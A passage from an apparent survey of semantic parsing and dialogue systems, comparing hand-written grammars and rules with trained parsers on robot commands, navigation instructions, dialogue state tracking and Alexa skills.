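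Packard handled words missing from the tables differently depending on their part of speech. The program treats an unknown verb as "move", the most common action, and ignores an unknown preposition in a description. If a noun is unknown, it rejects the whole analysis as probably wrong and tries the ERG's next one, continuing until it has a command that the planner accepts. It rarely has to go far down the list. On Packard's development data, the program could convert the ERG's top-ranked analysis for 87 percent of commands, so the ranking model was useful here too, even though developers had trained it on quite different text.

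Packard spent about two weeks, part-time, improving the conversion. A small tool compared the program's output with the correct RCL for 2,000 of the training commands and listed the most common mismatches. Each took between a few seconds and an hour to fix. The work went quickly because the grammar already existed.

Some commands still produced no acceptable result. For these, Packard trained the Berkeley parser, a standard program that learns a grammar from example trees, on a converted version of the RCL data. It always gives an answer, so its precision and recall are equal. Packard measured each part on 500 training commands that he had kept aside, and again on the contest's test commands:

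| Version | Precision, kept aside | Recall, kept aside | Precision, test | Recall, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules without planner | 90.7 | 88.0 | 92.1 | 80.3 |
| Rules with planner | 95.4 | 92.2 | 96.1 | 82.4 |
| Trained parser without planner | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| Both, with planner | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 |

The rules were just as precise on the test commands, but their recall fell by almost ten points, mainly because the ERG's coverage dropped from 98.6 to 91.0 percent. The trained parser lost nearly seven points as well, so something about the commands must have changed.

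Packard's explanation is that different people wrote the test commands. He had chosen his 500 commands at random from the training data, whereas the organizers took the first 2,500 commands in the collection for training and the rest for testing. Some players who appeared only in the later part began their commands with punctuation, and some called a square on the board a "cell". At reviewers' suggestion, Packard removed the punctuation and had the program read "cell" as "tile". Coverage returned to 98.6 percent, the recall of the rules alone rose to 91.1, and the full system reached 94.5.

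The trained parser raised the rules' score by about ten points before these two fixes and by only about three afterwards, so much of its contribution had been to compensate for two small gaps in the hand-written part. This was still useful, because a developer cannot fix a gap until somebody notices it.

### Shrdlite

A much smaller hand-written system nearly matched the best trained ones. *ShrdLite* (Ljunglöf, 2014) describes a grammar with 25 rules for combining phrases, 60 rules for words and a vocabulary of about 150 words and fixed expressions. One rule defines a command as a verb of movement, a thing and a destination. One person wrote the grammar in three or four days and the rest of the program in another two or three.

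Six more rules adjust the finished analysis. For example, "over" normally means that one object is above another, but "over the corner" has to become "within the corner", because RCL treats a corner as a region of the board.

Shrdlite has no learned weights. Its grammar gave 42 percent of the test commands more than one reading, and some had as many as 18. The program sends all the readings to the planner and discards those that make no sense on the board, which almost always leaves just one. If several remain, it picks the one with the smallest tree.

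Without the planner, the correct reading was still on the list for 86.1 percent of commands, but the preference for small trees selected it for only 51.5 percent. Ljunglöf had therefore described well what the commands could mean but had written almost nothing about which meaning was likely, and the planner made up for this.

The program also tolerates spelling mistakes and stray words. Each correction adds penalty points, and the parser stops when the total exceeds five. Skipping a word in the lexicon adds three points, and Ljunglöf had listed the full stop as a word. In the test set, 58 commands began with a row of two or three full stops. Skipping these added six or nine points, which exceeded the limit. Another 45 commands contained "cell", which the program treated as a misspelling of "cube".

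When Ljunglöf raised the limit to nine, the score rose from 86.1 to 93.5 percent. Adding "cell" to the lexicon brought it to 98.0. He made both changes after studying the errors in the test, and other teams could have improved their systems in the same way, so these scores are not contest results. But they do show that two faults, the low limit and the missing word, accounted for 108 of the 126 wrong answers.

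### How the trained systems compared

The trained systems had trouble with the new writers too. KUL-Eval learned a CCG lexicon and weights from the training commands. Mattelaer, Verbeke and Nitti (2014), in *KUL-Eval*, found that commands such as "pick up red block. put it on grey block" occurred 34 times in the test but never in training, where "and" always joined the two actions. The parser therefore often returned nothing for these commands. Ljunglöf could repair a gap like this by adding a rule, but KUL-Eval needed either training examples of the pattern or somebody to add the missing entry by hand.

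RoBox takes its lexicon directly from the training data, where annotators linked words to parts of the RCL. For a noun that was not in the training data, the parser tries the meanings of known nouns and uses the learned weights and the planner to choose between them (Evang and Bos, 2014). It also uses the planner during parsing. If no prism on the board stands on a cube, the parser immediately drops the reading of "put the prism on the cube" in which "the prism on the cube" describes a single object.

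RoBox's most impressive result was its score of 79.21 without the planner, almost 28 points above Shrdlite's. Using its learned weights, RoBox often picked the right reading of a command from the words alone. This was the clearest benefit of training in the contest, and it would matter most in applications where a program has no access to the scene.

AT&T's system divided the work among three trained models, which labelled the words, built the tree and identified what "it" and "one" referred to. Dukes reports that its developers tried training with only 500 commands. Word labelling became much worse, while the other two models did nearly as well. Apparently, a few hundred examples were enough for learning how commands are structured but did not cover all the words people use.

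*UWM* (Kate, 2014) required the least work from its builder. Kate trained an existing parser, KRISP, in less than a week, and spent most of that time running experiments. KRISP needed so much memory that Kate could train it on only 1,500 of the 2,500 training commands. It correctly translated all 15 test commands of three words or fewer, but only 71 percent of those with four to seven words and 22 percent of those with 16 to 19.

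The choice between the actions "drop" and "move" depends on the gripper, but KRISP received no information about the gripper. Kate suspected that the training data was inconsistent, because "place the red block on single blue block" had the action "drop" while "place red cube on grey cube" had "move". Mattelaer and colleagues found that their own parser chose the wrong action for 59 commands when it ignored the scene. UWM's score was therefore low partly because KRISP wasn't given information that any person giving or receiving the order would have.

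In this small world, writing Shrdlite by hand took about as long as training UWM. Both builders relied on the same annotated commands, which Ljunglöf read to work out which rules to write and Kate fed to a learning program. Hand-building would take more work than training in a larger domain, where one person could no longer read through the examples and remember the patterns.

### What the scores leave out

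Players of the online game typed over 10,000 commands, but the contest used only 3,409. The organizers kept a command only if the planner accepted its RCL and it produced the expected move in the simulator. Some of the rejected commands did not fit the scene, and others could not be written in RCL, which could not express negation or conditions. An order like "if the corner is empty, put the red cube there" therefore could not have been in the test. This selection helped every team, so even the best scores are a poor guide to how often a robot would do what a player asked.

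Exact matching had the opposite effect, because it gave no credit for nearly correct answers. KUL-Eval's score rises from 71.29 to 78.58 if each answer earns credit for the parts that match. Its errors included 17 cases of "region" instead of "edge" and eight of "left" instead of "right".

Partial credit scores some of these answers too highly, since a robot that puts a block on the wrong side has failed. But exact matching also scored some answers too low. In six cases, KUL-Eval produced a single "move" when the correct answer was "take" followed by "drop", and in five of them the blocks would have ended up in the same place. It would have been fairer to run each command and compare the resulting boards.

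### MARCO and the route instructions

Hand-built and trained systems were also tested on a harder task, following directions through a building. For *Walk the Talk*, MacMahon, Stankiewicz and Kuipers (2006) asked six people to explore three virtual buildings and then write directions between places in them from memory. Artzi and Zettlemoyer later used these directions to train the parser that learned words like "sofa" from people's routes. The directions are much less tidy than the robot commands, with misspellings, missing steps and confusions of left and right. Thirty-six other people who tried to follow them reached the right place 69 percent of the time.

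MacMahon and colleagues also built a program, MARCO, to follow the same directions. It translates each sentence into an action with conditions. "Turn to face the green hallway" becomes, in simplified form,

`Turn(until = (object = Path, appear = Green, side = Front))`

The executor then turns the simulated robot until its view matches the description. MARCO receives the view as a list of symbols for walls, floors and furniture, so it needs no computer vision. For an unknown word such as "futon", it searches WordNet for a more general term and finds "couch". It skips sentences it cannot parse, which often does no harm because people repeat themselves when giving directions.

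The most important part of MARCO fills in steps that the directions leave out. If the instruction is "Take the blue path to the chair" and the robot sees a blue path crossing the corridor ahead, it has to walk to the crossing, turn, look for the chair and perhaps turn around before it can follow the instruction as written. MARCO completed 61 percent of 682 sets of directions when it filled in these unstated steps, and 28 percent when it did not. On the directions that people had rated most highly, the full program succeeded 84 percent of the time and people succeeded 85 percent of the time.

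### A trained system on the same routes

Chen and Mooney (2011), in *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Navigation Instructions from Observations*, trained a program on these directions without giving it any word meanings. They split the directions into sentences and paired each sentence with what people did after reading it.

Their program first writes down those actions as a plan, and adds everything that was visible along the way. If someone walked two steps and turned left, the plan might also mention a sofa, a blue floor and a picture of a fish. Most of these details have nothing to do with the sentence. To find the relevant ones, the program scores every piece of a plan, g, as a possible meaning for a word or pair of words, w:

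`score(w, g) = p(g | w) − p(g | not w)`

Here p(g | w) is the share of sentences containing w whose plans include g, and p(g | not w) is the share among the other sentences. "Sofa" should get a high score with the piece of plan that mentions a sofa. A step forward appears in so many plans that it gets a low score with most words. The program uses the highest-scoring pairs to remove details from each plan that no word in its sentence accounts for. It then trains KRISP, the parser that Kate later used in the robot contest, to translate sentences into the cleaned-up plans.

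Chen and Mooney trained on two buildings and tested on the third. These are the percentages of trials that ended in exactly the right place:

| Follower | Single sentences | Whole routes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on plans inferred from people's actions | 54.40 | 16.18 |
| Trained on plans written by annotators | 58.29 | 26.15 |
| MARCO | 77.87 | 55.69 |
| People | Not tested | 69.64 |

The gap between MARCO and the trained program is much wider on whole routes, because one misunderstood sentence can send the robot down the wrong corridor. A route has five sentences on average. The trained program got 54.4 percent of sentences right, so if its mistakes were independent, it would complete about 5 percent of five-sentence routes. It did better, probably because some routes are easy throughout and later sentences can put the robot back on course.

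MARCO had a large advantage in this comparison because its builders had designed it for these buildings and, according to Chen and Mooney, hand-tuned it on the test data. We therefore can't tell from its score how well it would do with new writers. Packard's rules lost about ten points of recall when the writers changed, and MARCO might well have lost more. But even if it had lost 20 points, it would still have been far ahead of the trained program on whole routes.

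The trained program also succeeded partly because Chen and Mooney used MARCO's executor to carry out its plans. The executor could supply missing steps and recover from contradictions, such as an order to walk two steps to a chair three steps away. Since both systems used the same executor, the difference in their scores must come mainly from how they translated sentences into plans. Better training data would not have eliminated that difference, since the program completed only 26.15 percent of routes even when it learned from plans written by annotators.

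MARCO was only partly hand-written, because its parser used a grammar with probabilities attached to the rules. MacMahon and colleagues bypassed this parser in their test and supplied parse trees that people had checked, so their figure of 61 percent does not measure the parser's accuracy. Chen and Mooney say they tested the full system, including parsing. That may be why their figure for whole routes is lower, although they also used a slightly different set of directions.

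### Trained followers after 2011

Other researchers improved on the trained program over the next few years. Kim and Mooney learned a probabilistic grammar and later added a second model to rerank its output. Artzi and Zettlemoyer used CCG with their small hand-written lexicon, and Artzi, Das and Petrov then found a way to keep the learned lexicon compact. In *Listen, Attend, and Walk* (2015), Mei, Bansal and Walter replaced the lexicon, the grammar and the logical forms with a neural network.

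| Year | Follower | Single sentences | Whole routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Chen and Mooney | 54.40 | 16.18 |
| 2012 | Kim and Mooney | 57.22 | 20.17 |
| 2013 | Kim and Mooney, with reranking | 62.81 | 26.57 |
| 2013 | Artzi and Zettlemoyer | 65.28 | 31.93 |
| 2014 | Artzi, Das and Petrov | 64.36 | 35.44 |
| 2015 | Mei and colleagues | 69.98 | 26.07 |
| | MARCO, tuned on this data | 77.87 | 55.69 |

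Artzi and Zettlemoyer made their gains without MARCO's executor, which the trained systems of 2011 and 2012 had used. They wrote a simpler one that can insert up to two unstated series of actions before each stated one. Inserting these actions was as important for their parser as it had been for MARCO. In development tests on a cleaned-up version of the data, the system completed 59 percent of routes when it could insert them and 38 percent when it could not. They programmed this ability by hand, although the parser had learned most of its vocabulary.

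The cleaning made a great difference. Artzi and Zettlemoyer kept only accurate directions, each paired with one correct route, and their parser then completed 58 percent of whole routes in a held-out test. Comparing this with MARCO's similar score would be unfair, because MARCO was also tested on the bad directions.

Mei and colleagues' network reads the sentence in both directions and represents each word by a list of numbers that reflects the words around it. Before each action, it weights every word by its estimated relevance at that point. When the robot is looking at an easel, for example, the word "easel" can get a high weight. The network then combines the weighted words with a list of what is visible ahead, to the left and to the right, and chooses to turn, walk or stop. It has to learn what an easel is, and that it should turn before walking down a side corridor, from about 2,000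 sentences and the routes that people took.

This network had the best score of any trained system on single sentences but scored below both CCG parsers on whole routes. Some earlier researchers had used the test building to decide when to stop training, which gives a system a small unfair advantage. When Mei and colleagues did the same for comparison, their scores rose to 71.05 on single sentences and 30.34 on whole routes. Many of the failures were near misses. The network finished within one intersection of the goal on 43 percent of whole routes and within three on 72 percent.

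The single-sentence scores may make all these systems look better than they were. *A new dataset and model for learning to understand navigational instructions* (2018) points out that a third of the instructions require no perception and that more than half call for at most one movement before stopping. A program could learn that "move to the chair" means one step forward because the chair was always one step away in training. Mistakes in the data, however, lower the scores. According to Mei and colleagues, about a fifth of the sentences have no feasible path.

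By 2015, no trained system had matched MARCO's score on this collection, and nobody had tested MARCO on directions its builders had not seen. These scores are little guide to what is possible in 2026, because a current language model has learned from an enormous amount of text before anyone gives it a direction to follow. The 2015 network learned its English from a couple of thousand sentences about corridors.

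### Spoken commands and the people who give them

Two comparisons using spoken commands show how much the result can depend on the speaker. In *Effective and Robust Natural Language Understanding for Human Robot Interaction* (2014), Bastianelli, Castellucci and colleagues compared a hand-written grammar with a trained system on commands for a household robot, such as "bring the can in the trash bin". The grammar's rule for bringing requires a suitable verb, an object from a list of things the robot can carry, and a destination. The trained system combines Google's speech recognizer with a standard parser and a program that identifies the action and its details. They trained that program on 5,162 general English sentences and two thirds of the robot commands.

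These are F1 scores for identifying the action alone:

| Commands | Grammar | Trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences generated by the grammar | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Free speech by people who knew its vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Commands people thought up for a home robot | 0.11 | 0.53 |

Much of the grammar's collapse on the last set came from speech recognition errors. The grammar also controlled the speech recognizer, which tried to fit whatever it heard to sentences the grammar allowed. This recognizer's word error rate on these commands was 80 percent, compared with 36 percent for Google's. The test therefore cannot show how well the grammar would have handled the same commands in writing. The trained system was not good enough for a household either. Its F1 score on the last set for getting the whole command right, including the object and the destination, was 0.18, rising to 0.65 with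 correct transcripts.

Nine years earlier, *Comparison of Grammar-Based and Statistical Language Models Trained on the Same Data* (Hockey and Rayner, 2005) had reported the opposite result for Clarissa, a spoken assistant that helped astronauts on the International Space Station work through procedures. Hockey and Rayner built two speech recognizers from the same 3,297 examples. One used an ordinary statistical model of which words follow each other. For the other, a program used the examples to cut a general hand-written grammar down to the constructions Clarissa needed and to attach probabilities to them. The grammar-based system misunderstood 6.0 percent of 8,158 test utterances, compared with 9.6 percent for the statistical system.

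Both versions relied on hand-written patterns to map words to meanings. One pattern treated "decrease" or "reduce" followed by "volume" as a request to turn the sound down. The grammar's advantage came partly from better recognition, with a word error rate of 6.3 percent instead of 7.4. It also produced logical forms, so the developers could write patterns that checked whether "volume" was the object of "decrease".

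The test utterances came from Clarissa's developers. Hockey and Rayner had also recorded novices but excluded those recordings because the few astronauts they had data from did far better than nearly all the novices. This was reasonable for a system with a handful of highly trained users, but a company selling a robot to the public could not have excluded novices.

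## Keeping track of what a user wants over a dialogue

The robot contest tested one complete command at a time. People who phone a service to find a restaurant usually spread the request over several turns, change their minds and answer questions with a word or two. The service needs a record, called the dialogue state, of what the caller wants so far. A component called a tracker updates this record after each turn.

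### Four turns of a restaurant search

Suppose a restaurant service keeps a form with three slots for the caller's goals, plus a note of any information the caller has just asked for. This is how the form should look after each turn of an invented call:

| Turn | Caller's words | Price | Food | Area | Asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'd like a cheap Thai restaurant" | cheap | Thai | | |
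| 2 | "Somewhere downtown" | cheap | Thai | centre | |
| 3 | "Actually, make it Italian" | cheap | Italian | centre | |
| 4 | "Where is it?" | cheap | Italian | centre | address |

In turn 2, the tracker has to match "downtown" with the value "centre". In turn 3, it has to replace the food but keep the price and the area. "It" in turn 4 refers to the restaurant the service just suggested, and the question doesn't change the caller's goals.

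The service can turn the form directly into a database query, so the form takes the place of a logical form. *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System* (2016) therefore describes tracking as a simple version of semantic parsing.

Speech recognition makes tracking much harder. A recognizer often returns several guesses with confidence scores, and a separate program extracts slots and values from them. For turn 1, the result might be "cheap" and "Thai" with a score of 0.6, and "cheap" alone with 0.3. Adding the scores for each value gives 0.9 for cheap and 0.6 for Thai. Many trackers therefore store a probability for each value instead of a single answer.

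### Rules for updating the form

Wang and Lemon (2013), in *A Simple and Generic Belief Tracking Mechanism*, wrote a tracker with five rules and no training data. When the caller appears to mention a value, its probability rises:

`new = 1 − (1 − old) × (1 − score)`

If "Thai" comes up twice with a score of 0.6, its probability is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. This is the chance that at least one of the two guesses is right, provided that the errors are independent. When the caller seems to reject a value, the probability falls:

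`new = old × (1 − score)`

Another rule makes the same changes when the caller answers "yes" or "no" to a request for confirmation. The fourth rule covers values that the service repeats in passing, as in "Thai food. Which part of town?" If the caller doesn't object, the tracker treats Thai as certain. Under the last rule, the tracker drops any value that the service has said it cannot provide. If the probabilities for one slot add up to more than 1, the tracker scales them down.

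Wang and Lemon assumed that callers keep the same goal unless they explicitly start again. Henderson, Thomson and Williams (2014), in *The Third Dialog State Tracking Challenge*, describe another hand-written rule that allows for changes of mind:

`new = old × (1 − total) + score`

Here "total" is the sum of this turn's scores for all values of the slot, so strong evidence for a new value pushes out the old one. (The published formula leaves out the "1 −", which must be a slip, because the tracker would then forget the food whenever the caller talked about something else.) The two methods give different results for the food slot in the example:

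| Turn | Evidence about food | Wang and Lemon's rules | Rule that allows changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thai, 0.6 | Thai 0.60 | Thai 0.60 |
| 2 | The caller doesn't object to "Thai food" | Thai 1.00 | Thai 0.60 |
| 3 | Italian, 0.8 | Thai 0.56, Italian 0.44 | Thai 0.12, Italian 0.80 |

Wang and Lemon's rules assume that a caller's goals don't change, so a service using them would go on suggesting Thai restaurants to a caller who had since asked for another cuisine. The assumption was reasonable for the bus timetable calls they designed the rules for, but in one collection of restaurant calls, 41 percent of callers changed at least one goal.

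A trained tracker learns from labelled dialogues to map the recognizer's output to a probability for every value of every slot. It can pick up regularities that are hard to anticipate, such as two words that a recognizer tends to confuse. Wang and Lemon acknowledge that their rules can't do this. If the recognizer makes the same mistake twice, the first formula makes the tracker more confident in the wrong value.

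### The tracking challenges

In 2013 and 2014, researchers held three contests, the Dialog State Tracking Challenges, to compare trackers on the same recorded conversations. The first used calls to bus information services in Pittsburgh. Wang and Lemon's rule-based tracker competed against 26 trained trackers from eight other teams.

The rules ranked around the middle on calls to a service that was well represented in the training data. On calls to a different version of that service, they beat nearly all the trained trackers except one team's. They also beat most of the trained trackers on a third set of calls, which had little similar training data. This suggests that rules are most useful where training data is scarce or doesn't quite match.

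The fourth set contradicts that explanation, because many trained trackers did better than the rules even though its calls came from a service absent from the training data. Wang and Lemon found that this service gave very high confidence scores to many wrong guesses. The rules depend heavily on those scores, and the trained trackers apparently recovered better when the scores were misleading. On all the sets, the rules were also much worse at giving right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones, which matters when a service has to decide when to ask "Did you say Thai?"

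The second and third challenges, both from 2014, switched to the topic of restaurants in Cambridge, England. In the third, the test calls also covered pubs and coffee shops and included slots missing from the training data, such as whether a pub had a television. The recognizer's word error rate was 31.5 percent. Henderson and colleagues' main measure was joint goal accuracy, the share of turns in which every goal on the form is right. This measure is harsh because a tracker that misses "downtown" in the example and never recovers gets only one turn out of four right.

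These are the best scores in each category, as percentages. "Type of search" means whether the caller is giving requirements, naming a restaurant, asking for alternatives or saying goodbye.

| | Joint goals | Type of search | Information asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the organizers' hand-written trackers | 57.5 | 96.7 | 77.8 |
| Best of the 28 entries | 64.6 | 97.0 | 94.9 |

Only half of the entries beat the best hand-written tracker on goals. The winner's seven-point lead was useful, but part of it came from better information. The hand-written trackers used only the list of slots and values that the understanding program had extracted. Four teams also used the recognizer's text, which a hand-written tracker could have searched too, and on 3 to 7 percent of turns their trackers found goals missing from that list.

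Relative to the hand-written tracker, three teams' trackers did worse on the old slots, for which the teams had training examples, than on the new ones. Henderson and colleagues suggest that these teams had fitted their trackers too closely to the training calls.

### A synonym list against word vectors

Trackers that worked directly from the recognizer's text had a vocabulary problem. Many of them replaced each value with a general label, so "I want Thai food" became "I want VALUE food", and what they learned from Thai also applied to Italian. But a program has to find the value before it can replace it, and exact matching misses "downtown" unless somebody has listed it as another word for the centre.

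Builders therefore wrote small semantic dictionaries. In *Neural Belief Tracker*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) show one that lists "affordable", "budget" and "inexpensive" under "cheap", and test whether word vectors could do the same job. A word vector is a list of numbers (300 here) that represents a word, and words used in similar ways get similar numbers.

Their tracker makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each possible slot and value, such as price = cheap. It condenses the caller's words into one vector, r, and the slot and value into another, c, then multiplies them number by number:

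`d = r ⊗ c`

Trained layers turn the result into a probability. Training doesn't change the word vectors, so the tracker can recognize "inexpensive" by its closeness to "cheap" even if "inexpensive" never occurred in the training dialogues.

The tracker also takes account of what the service has just said. After "How about Turkish food?", it multiplies r by a measure of how closely the candidate matches food = Turkish, so a "yes" counts mainly towards food = Turkish. OntoAgent's hand-written entry for "yes" does a similar job with a procedure that looks for the open question.

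Mrkšić and colleagues used two collections of dialogues about Cambridge restaurants, with the same three goal slots. DSTC2, from the second challenge, consists of spoken calls to an automatic service. For WOZ 2.0, people typed their requests, and other people played the part of the service. The scores are percentages of turns:

| Tracker | DSTC2 goals | DSTC2 requests | WOZ 2.0 goals | WOZ 2.0 requests |
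|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 69.1 | 95.7 | 70.8 | 87.1 |
| Exact matching with dictionary | 72.9 | 95.7 | 83.7 | 87.6 |
| Word vectors, simpler network | 72.6 | 96.4 | 84.4 | 91.2 |
| Word vectors, convolutional network | 73.4 | 96.5 | 84.2 | 91.6 |

The three rephrasings in the DSTC2 dictionary added 3.8 points, and the 38 in the WOZ 2.0 dictionary added 12.9. The difference comes from how people talked. Callers to DSTC2's automatic service soon learned to use words it could handle, and most of the remaining errors came from speech recognition. With accurate transcripts of the same calls, the researchers' tracker got 96 percent of the goals right. The people typing for WOZ 2.0 had no reason to simplify their language, because a person was reading it.

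Word vectors tracked users' goals as well as the dictionaries did, but not clearly better. For a service this small, somebody could write the 38 rephrasings in an afternoon. Mrkšić and colleagues argue that this wouldn't be practical for a large subject, or for languages like Italian and German, whose words take many more forms. That is plausible, but the experiment covers only three slots in English.

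It also matters which vectors the tracker uses. These are the goal scores for the convolutional network:

| Word vectors | DSTC2 | WOZ 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 64.2 | 81.2 |
| GloVe, learned from which words occur together | 69.0 | 80.1 |
| GloVe, adjusted with a database of paraphrases | 73.4 | 84.2 |

Even with random vectors, the tracker scored over 10 points higher on WOZ 2.0 than exact matching without a dictionary, so it must have learned many of the synonyms from the 600 training dialogues. Ordinary GloVe vectors didn't help on this dataset, probably because words like "north" and "south" occur in similar contexts and so get similar vectors, though a restaurant service must tell them apart. The best results depended on the paraphrase database, which supplied information about synonyms, much as the dictionaries did.

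People still wrote the list of slots and values, along with the rule for carrying probabilities from one turn to the next:

`new = 0.55 × this turn's probability + 0.45 × old`

The tracker accepts a value only if its probability is at least 0.5. One clear mention gives a value 0.55, while a value that the caller doesn't mention again can keep at most 0.45, so in practice the tracker uses the latest clear mention. The researchers chose 0.55 by testing on DSTC2, and a new subject might need a different number. Mrkšić and Vulić (2018) replaced this rule with a learned one in *Fully Statistical Neural Belief Tracking* to avoid retuning it by hand, and reported competitive results in three languages.

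### Programs in place of a form

A form has trouble with a request like "Find somewhere to eat near my three o'clock meeting", because the area depends on a calendar entry. Bufe, Burkett and colleagues (2020), in *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis*, replaced the form with a graph of calculations. The work came from Semantic Machines, a group at Microsoft. A trained model translates each thing the user says into a short program, which adds to the graph. In simplified notation, the request might become

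`find(restaurant, near = place(meeting(time = 15:00)))`

People design the functions, including two that refer back to earlier turns. One, `refer`, searches the graph for something already mentioned, so "Where is it?" could become `address(refer(restaurant))`. The other, `revise`, changes part of an earlier calculation and reuses the rest. If the user says "Sorry, I meant the four o'clock meeting", the program can change the time and repeat the search without the user having to ask for a restaurant again.

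These functions simplify what the trained model has to predict. For "Where is it?", the model only predicts a call to `refer`, and the system then finds the restaurant. Bufe and colleagues report that their representation let a standard neural network match the best specialized tracker on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues that move between subjects such as restaurants and hotels.

The drawback is that the training data takes a long time to annotate. Annotators had to write programs for SMCalFlow, the large collection of dialogues released with the system, and *Simplifying Dataflow Dialogue Design* (2022) estimates that this probably took thousands of hours. For a restaurant form, they only need to label a few slots and values per turn, which is much easier.

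Later work tried to make the method easier to use. *Dataflow Dialogue Generation* (Meron and Guimarães, 2023) used OpenDF, an implementation with simpler annotations, and added a simulated user so that the program could generate both sides of a conversation. These conversations could supply training examples without annotators, but they would contain only the kinds of requests the simulator can make.

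### OntoAgent's case against a dialogue model

McShane and colleagues argue that an agent that understands what people mean doesn't need a separate model of dialogue. Many dialogue systems label each utterance as, for example, a question, a statement or an apology, and use the labels to predict what comes next. But the label for a "who" question doesn't include what the person is asking. The label can also depend too much on wording, since "I need to know who came" asks for the same information as "Who came?"

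They also object to separating speech from other actions. Someone can answer a question with a shrug, or offer a muffin by pointing at it and raising their eyebrows. OntoAgent therefore describes asking a question in its ontology as it would any other event, with a note of what usually happens next. A simplified entry for a yes-or-no question looks like this:

```
REQUEST-INFO-YN
  AGENT         HUMAN-1
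  BENEFICIARY   HUMAN-2
  HAPPENS-NEXT  usually:   HUMAN-2 responds to the question
                possibly:  HUMAN-2 does something else
```

More general concepts supply broader expectations. After any act of communication, the other person may reply, do something or just listen. Just listening would be an odd response to a request for information, so the entry for such requests omits it. These expectations help the agent interpret fragments such as "yes". They also apply across subjects, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether a conversation is about cooking or lawn mowers. This is useful because people often mix subjects.

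This is a good argument against treating labels as a substitute for meaning. The tracking challenges don't test it, because their forms already contained part of the content, namely the price, food and area that the caller wanted. The challenges also show that a spoken system needs to weigh its expectations against uncertain speech recognition, which the argument doesn't address. An entry like the one above ranks a direct response ahead of other reactions, but it gives no way to weigh that expectation against a recognizer's score of 0.6 for "Thai". A spoken version of OntoAgent would need one, whether or not it was called a dialogue model.

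### Language models as trackers

Many systems built on language models still record what the user wants in a form. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) describes a common design in which the model reads the conversation and writes a line such as "Restaurant {food = Italian, area = center}". The system uses this line to query its database, and the model then chooses an action and writes the reply. One model now replaces most of the separate components, but the slots and the database are much like those of 2014.

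In published tests from 2025 and 2026, models trained for tracking still did better than general language models given only instructions. *GEM* (2026) reports a joint goal accuracy of 65.19 percent on a version of MultiWOZ for a system that includes a small trained language model and a network representing the dialogue's structure. The best general language model it tested scored 38.43 percent. For spoken dialogues, *Joint Speech and Text Training for LLM-Based End-to-End Spoken Dialogue State Tracking* (2025) found that Google's Gemma 3 models trained on the task did significantly better than the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash given only instructions.

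A language model can get these scores and still understand most requests. *ESAinsTOD* (2026) defines joint goal accuracy as requiring every slot and value to match the annotators' record exactly. If a form has five slots and a model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, it will get all five right only 77 percent of the time. Training also teaches a model the annotators' conventions, such as whether to fill in a slot when the user accepts a suggestion without repeating it. Both comparisons predate the strongest models of late 2026, so they are weak evidence of how well those models would do.

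## Voice assistants, from lists of intents to language models that call functions

A restaurant service deals with one subject, but voice assistants such as Apple's Siri (2011) and Amazon's Alexa (2014) had to handle music, weather, timers, shopping and much else. They therefore first had to decide which subject a request belonged to. Then, much as with the restaurant form, the assistant chose an intent (the action the user wanted) from a fixed list and filled in its slots.

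### A horoscope from Alexa

*Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) describes the Alexa Skills Kit, which let outside developers add abilities, called skills, to Amazon's Alexa. By November 2017, they had built more than 25,000 skills with it.

One example in the kit's documentation is a skill that reads out horoscopes. The developer defines an intent called GetHoroscope with two slots. One is Sign, for which the developer supplies a list of star signs, and the other is Date, for which Amazon supplies the possible values. The developer also writes some sample sentences:

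```
GetHoroscope what is the horoscope for {Sign}
GetHoroscope what will the horoscope for {Sign} be on {Date}
GetHoroscope get me my horoscope
GetHoroscope {Sign}
```

Suppose that a user has opened this skill and asks, "What will the horoscope for Leo be on Friday?" Alexa turns the speech into text, picks the intent and finds the two slot values. It then sends the developer's web service a structured request, which in simplified form looks like this:

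`{"intent": "GetHoroscope", "slots": {"Sign": "Leo", "Date": "2017-11-17"}}`

The service looks up the horoscope and returns a text for Alexa to read aloud. Hand-written and trained parts work side by side at almost every step:

| Step | Written by hand | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Turning speech into text | Sample sentences, which make the skill's own wording more likely | General models of speech and word order |
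| Choosing a domain or skill | The skill's name and rules for matching it | Models that match requests to domains and skills |
| Choosing an intent | The list of intents and the sample sentences | A classifier |
| Filling slots | The list of slots and their possible values | A program that labels words |
| Calling the service | The developer's code | Nothing |

Alexa uses the sample sentences in two ways. First, it compiles them into a recognizer that accepts exactly those sentences, with any listed value in each slot. If the only dates were the seven days of the week, the four lines above would cover 109 sentences. Developers could rely on these sentences to work every time.

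The exact recognizer cannot match "What will the horoscope for Leo be tomorrow?", because the sample sentence has "on" before the date. For such requests, Alexa uses models trained on sentences that it generates from the same samples. By default, it gives every intent equal weight in this training data, since a developer may write 50 samples for one intent and four for another without expecting users to use the first more often.

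A few dozen sentences are very little to learn from, so the trained models also use lists of names and other words. If "Leo" and "Virgo" are both on the list of star signs, a model can apply what it learned about one to the other. Kumar and colleagues warn that a model can rely too heavily on these lists and learn too little from the surrounding words. They recommend a training method that discourages this.

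The system also had to train a new skill's models in minutes, so that developers could test a change and try again. Amazon accepted some loss of accuracy to train them this quickly. It isolated skills to keep them from interfering with each other, so a user couldn't ask Alexa to set a timer while the horoscope skill was open.

Kumar and colleagues compare an intent to a function in a program and its slots to the function's parameters. They chose this simple format so that Amazon could replace the models behind it without making developers rewrite their skills. A current language model that calls functions outputs a function's name and parameter values, in almost the same form as the request for Leo's horoscope.

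### One meaning for "turn on"

Separate lists of intents became a problem as Alexa grew. In *The Alexa Meaning Representation Language*, Kollar, Berry and colleagues (2018) compare "turn on the living room lights" with "turn on the song Thriller by Michael Jackson". The existing system assigned the first sentence an intent for activating devices and the second an intent for listening to music. Similar wording could belong to different domains, and adding a feature to one domain could make the system less accurate in another.

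Some requests also belonged to two domains. "Find me a restaurant near the Sharks game" involves both local businesses and sport. "Play Hunger Games and turn the lights down to 3" needs two intents, but the standard format allowed only one.

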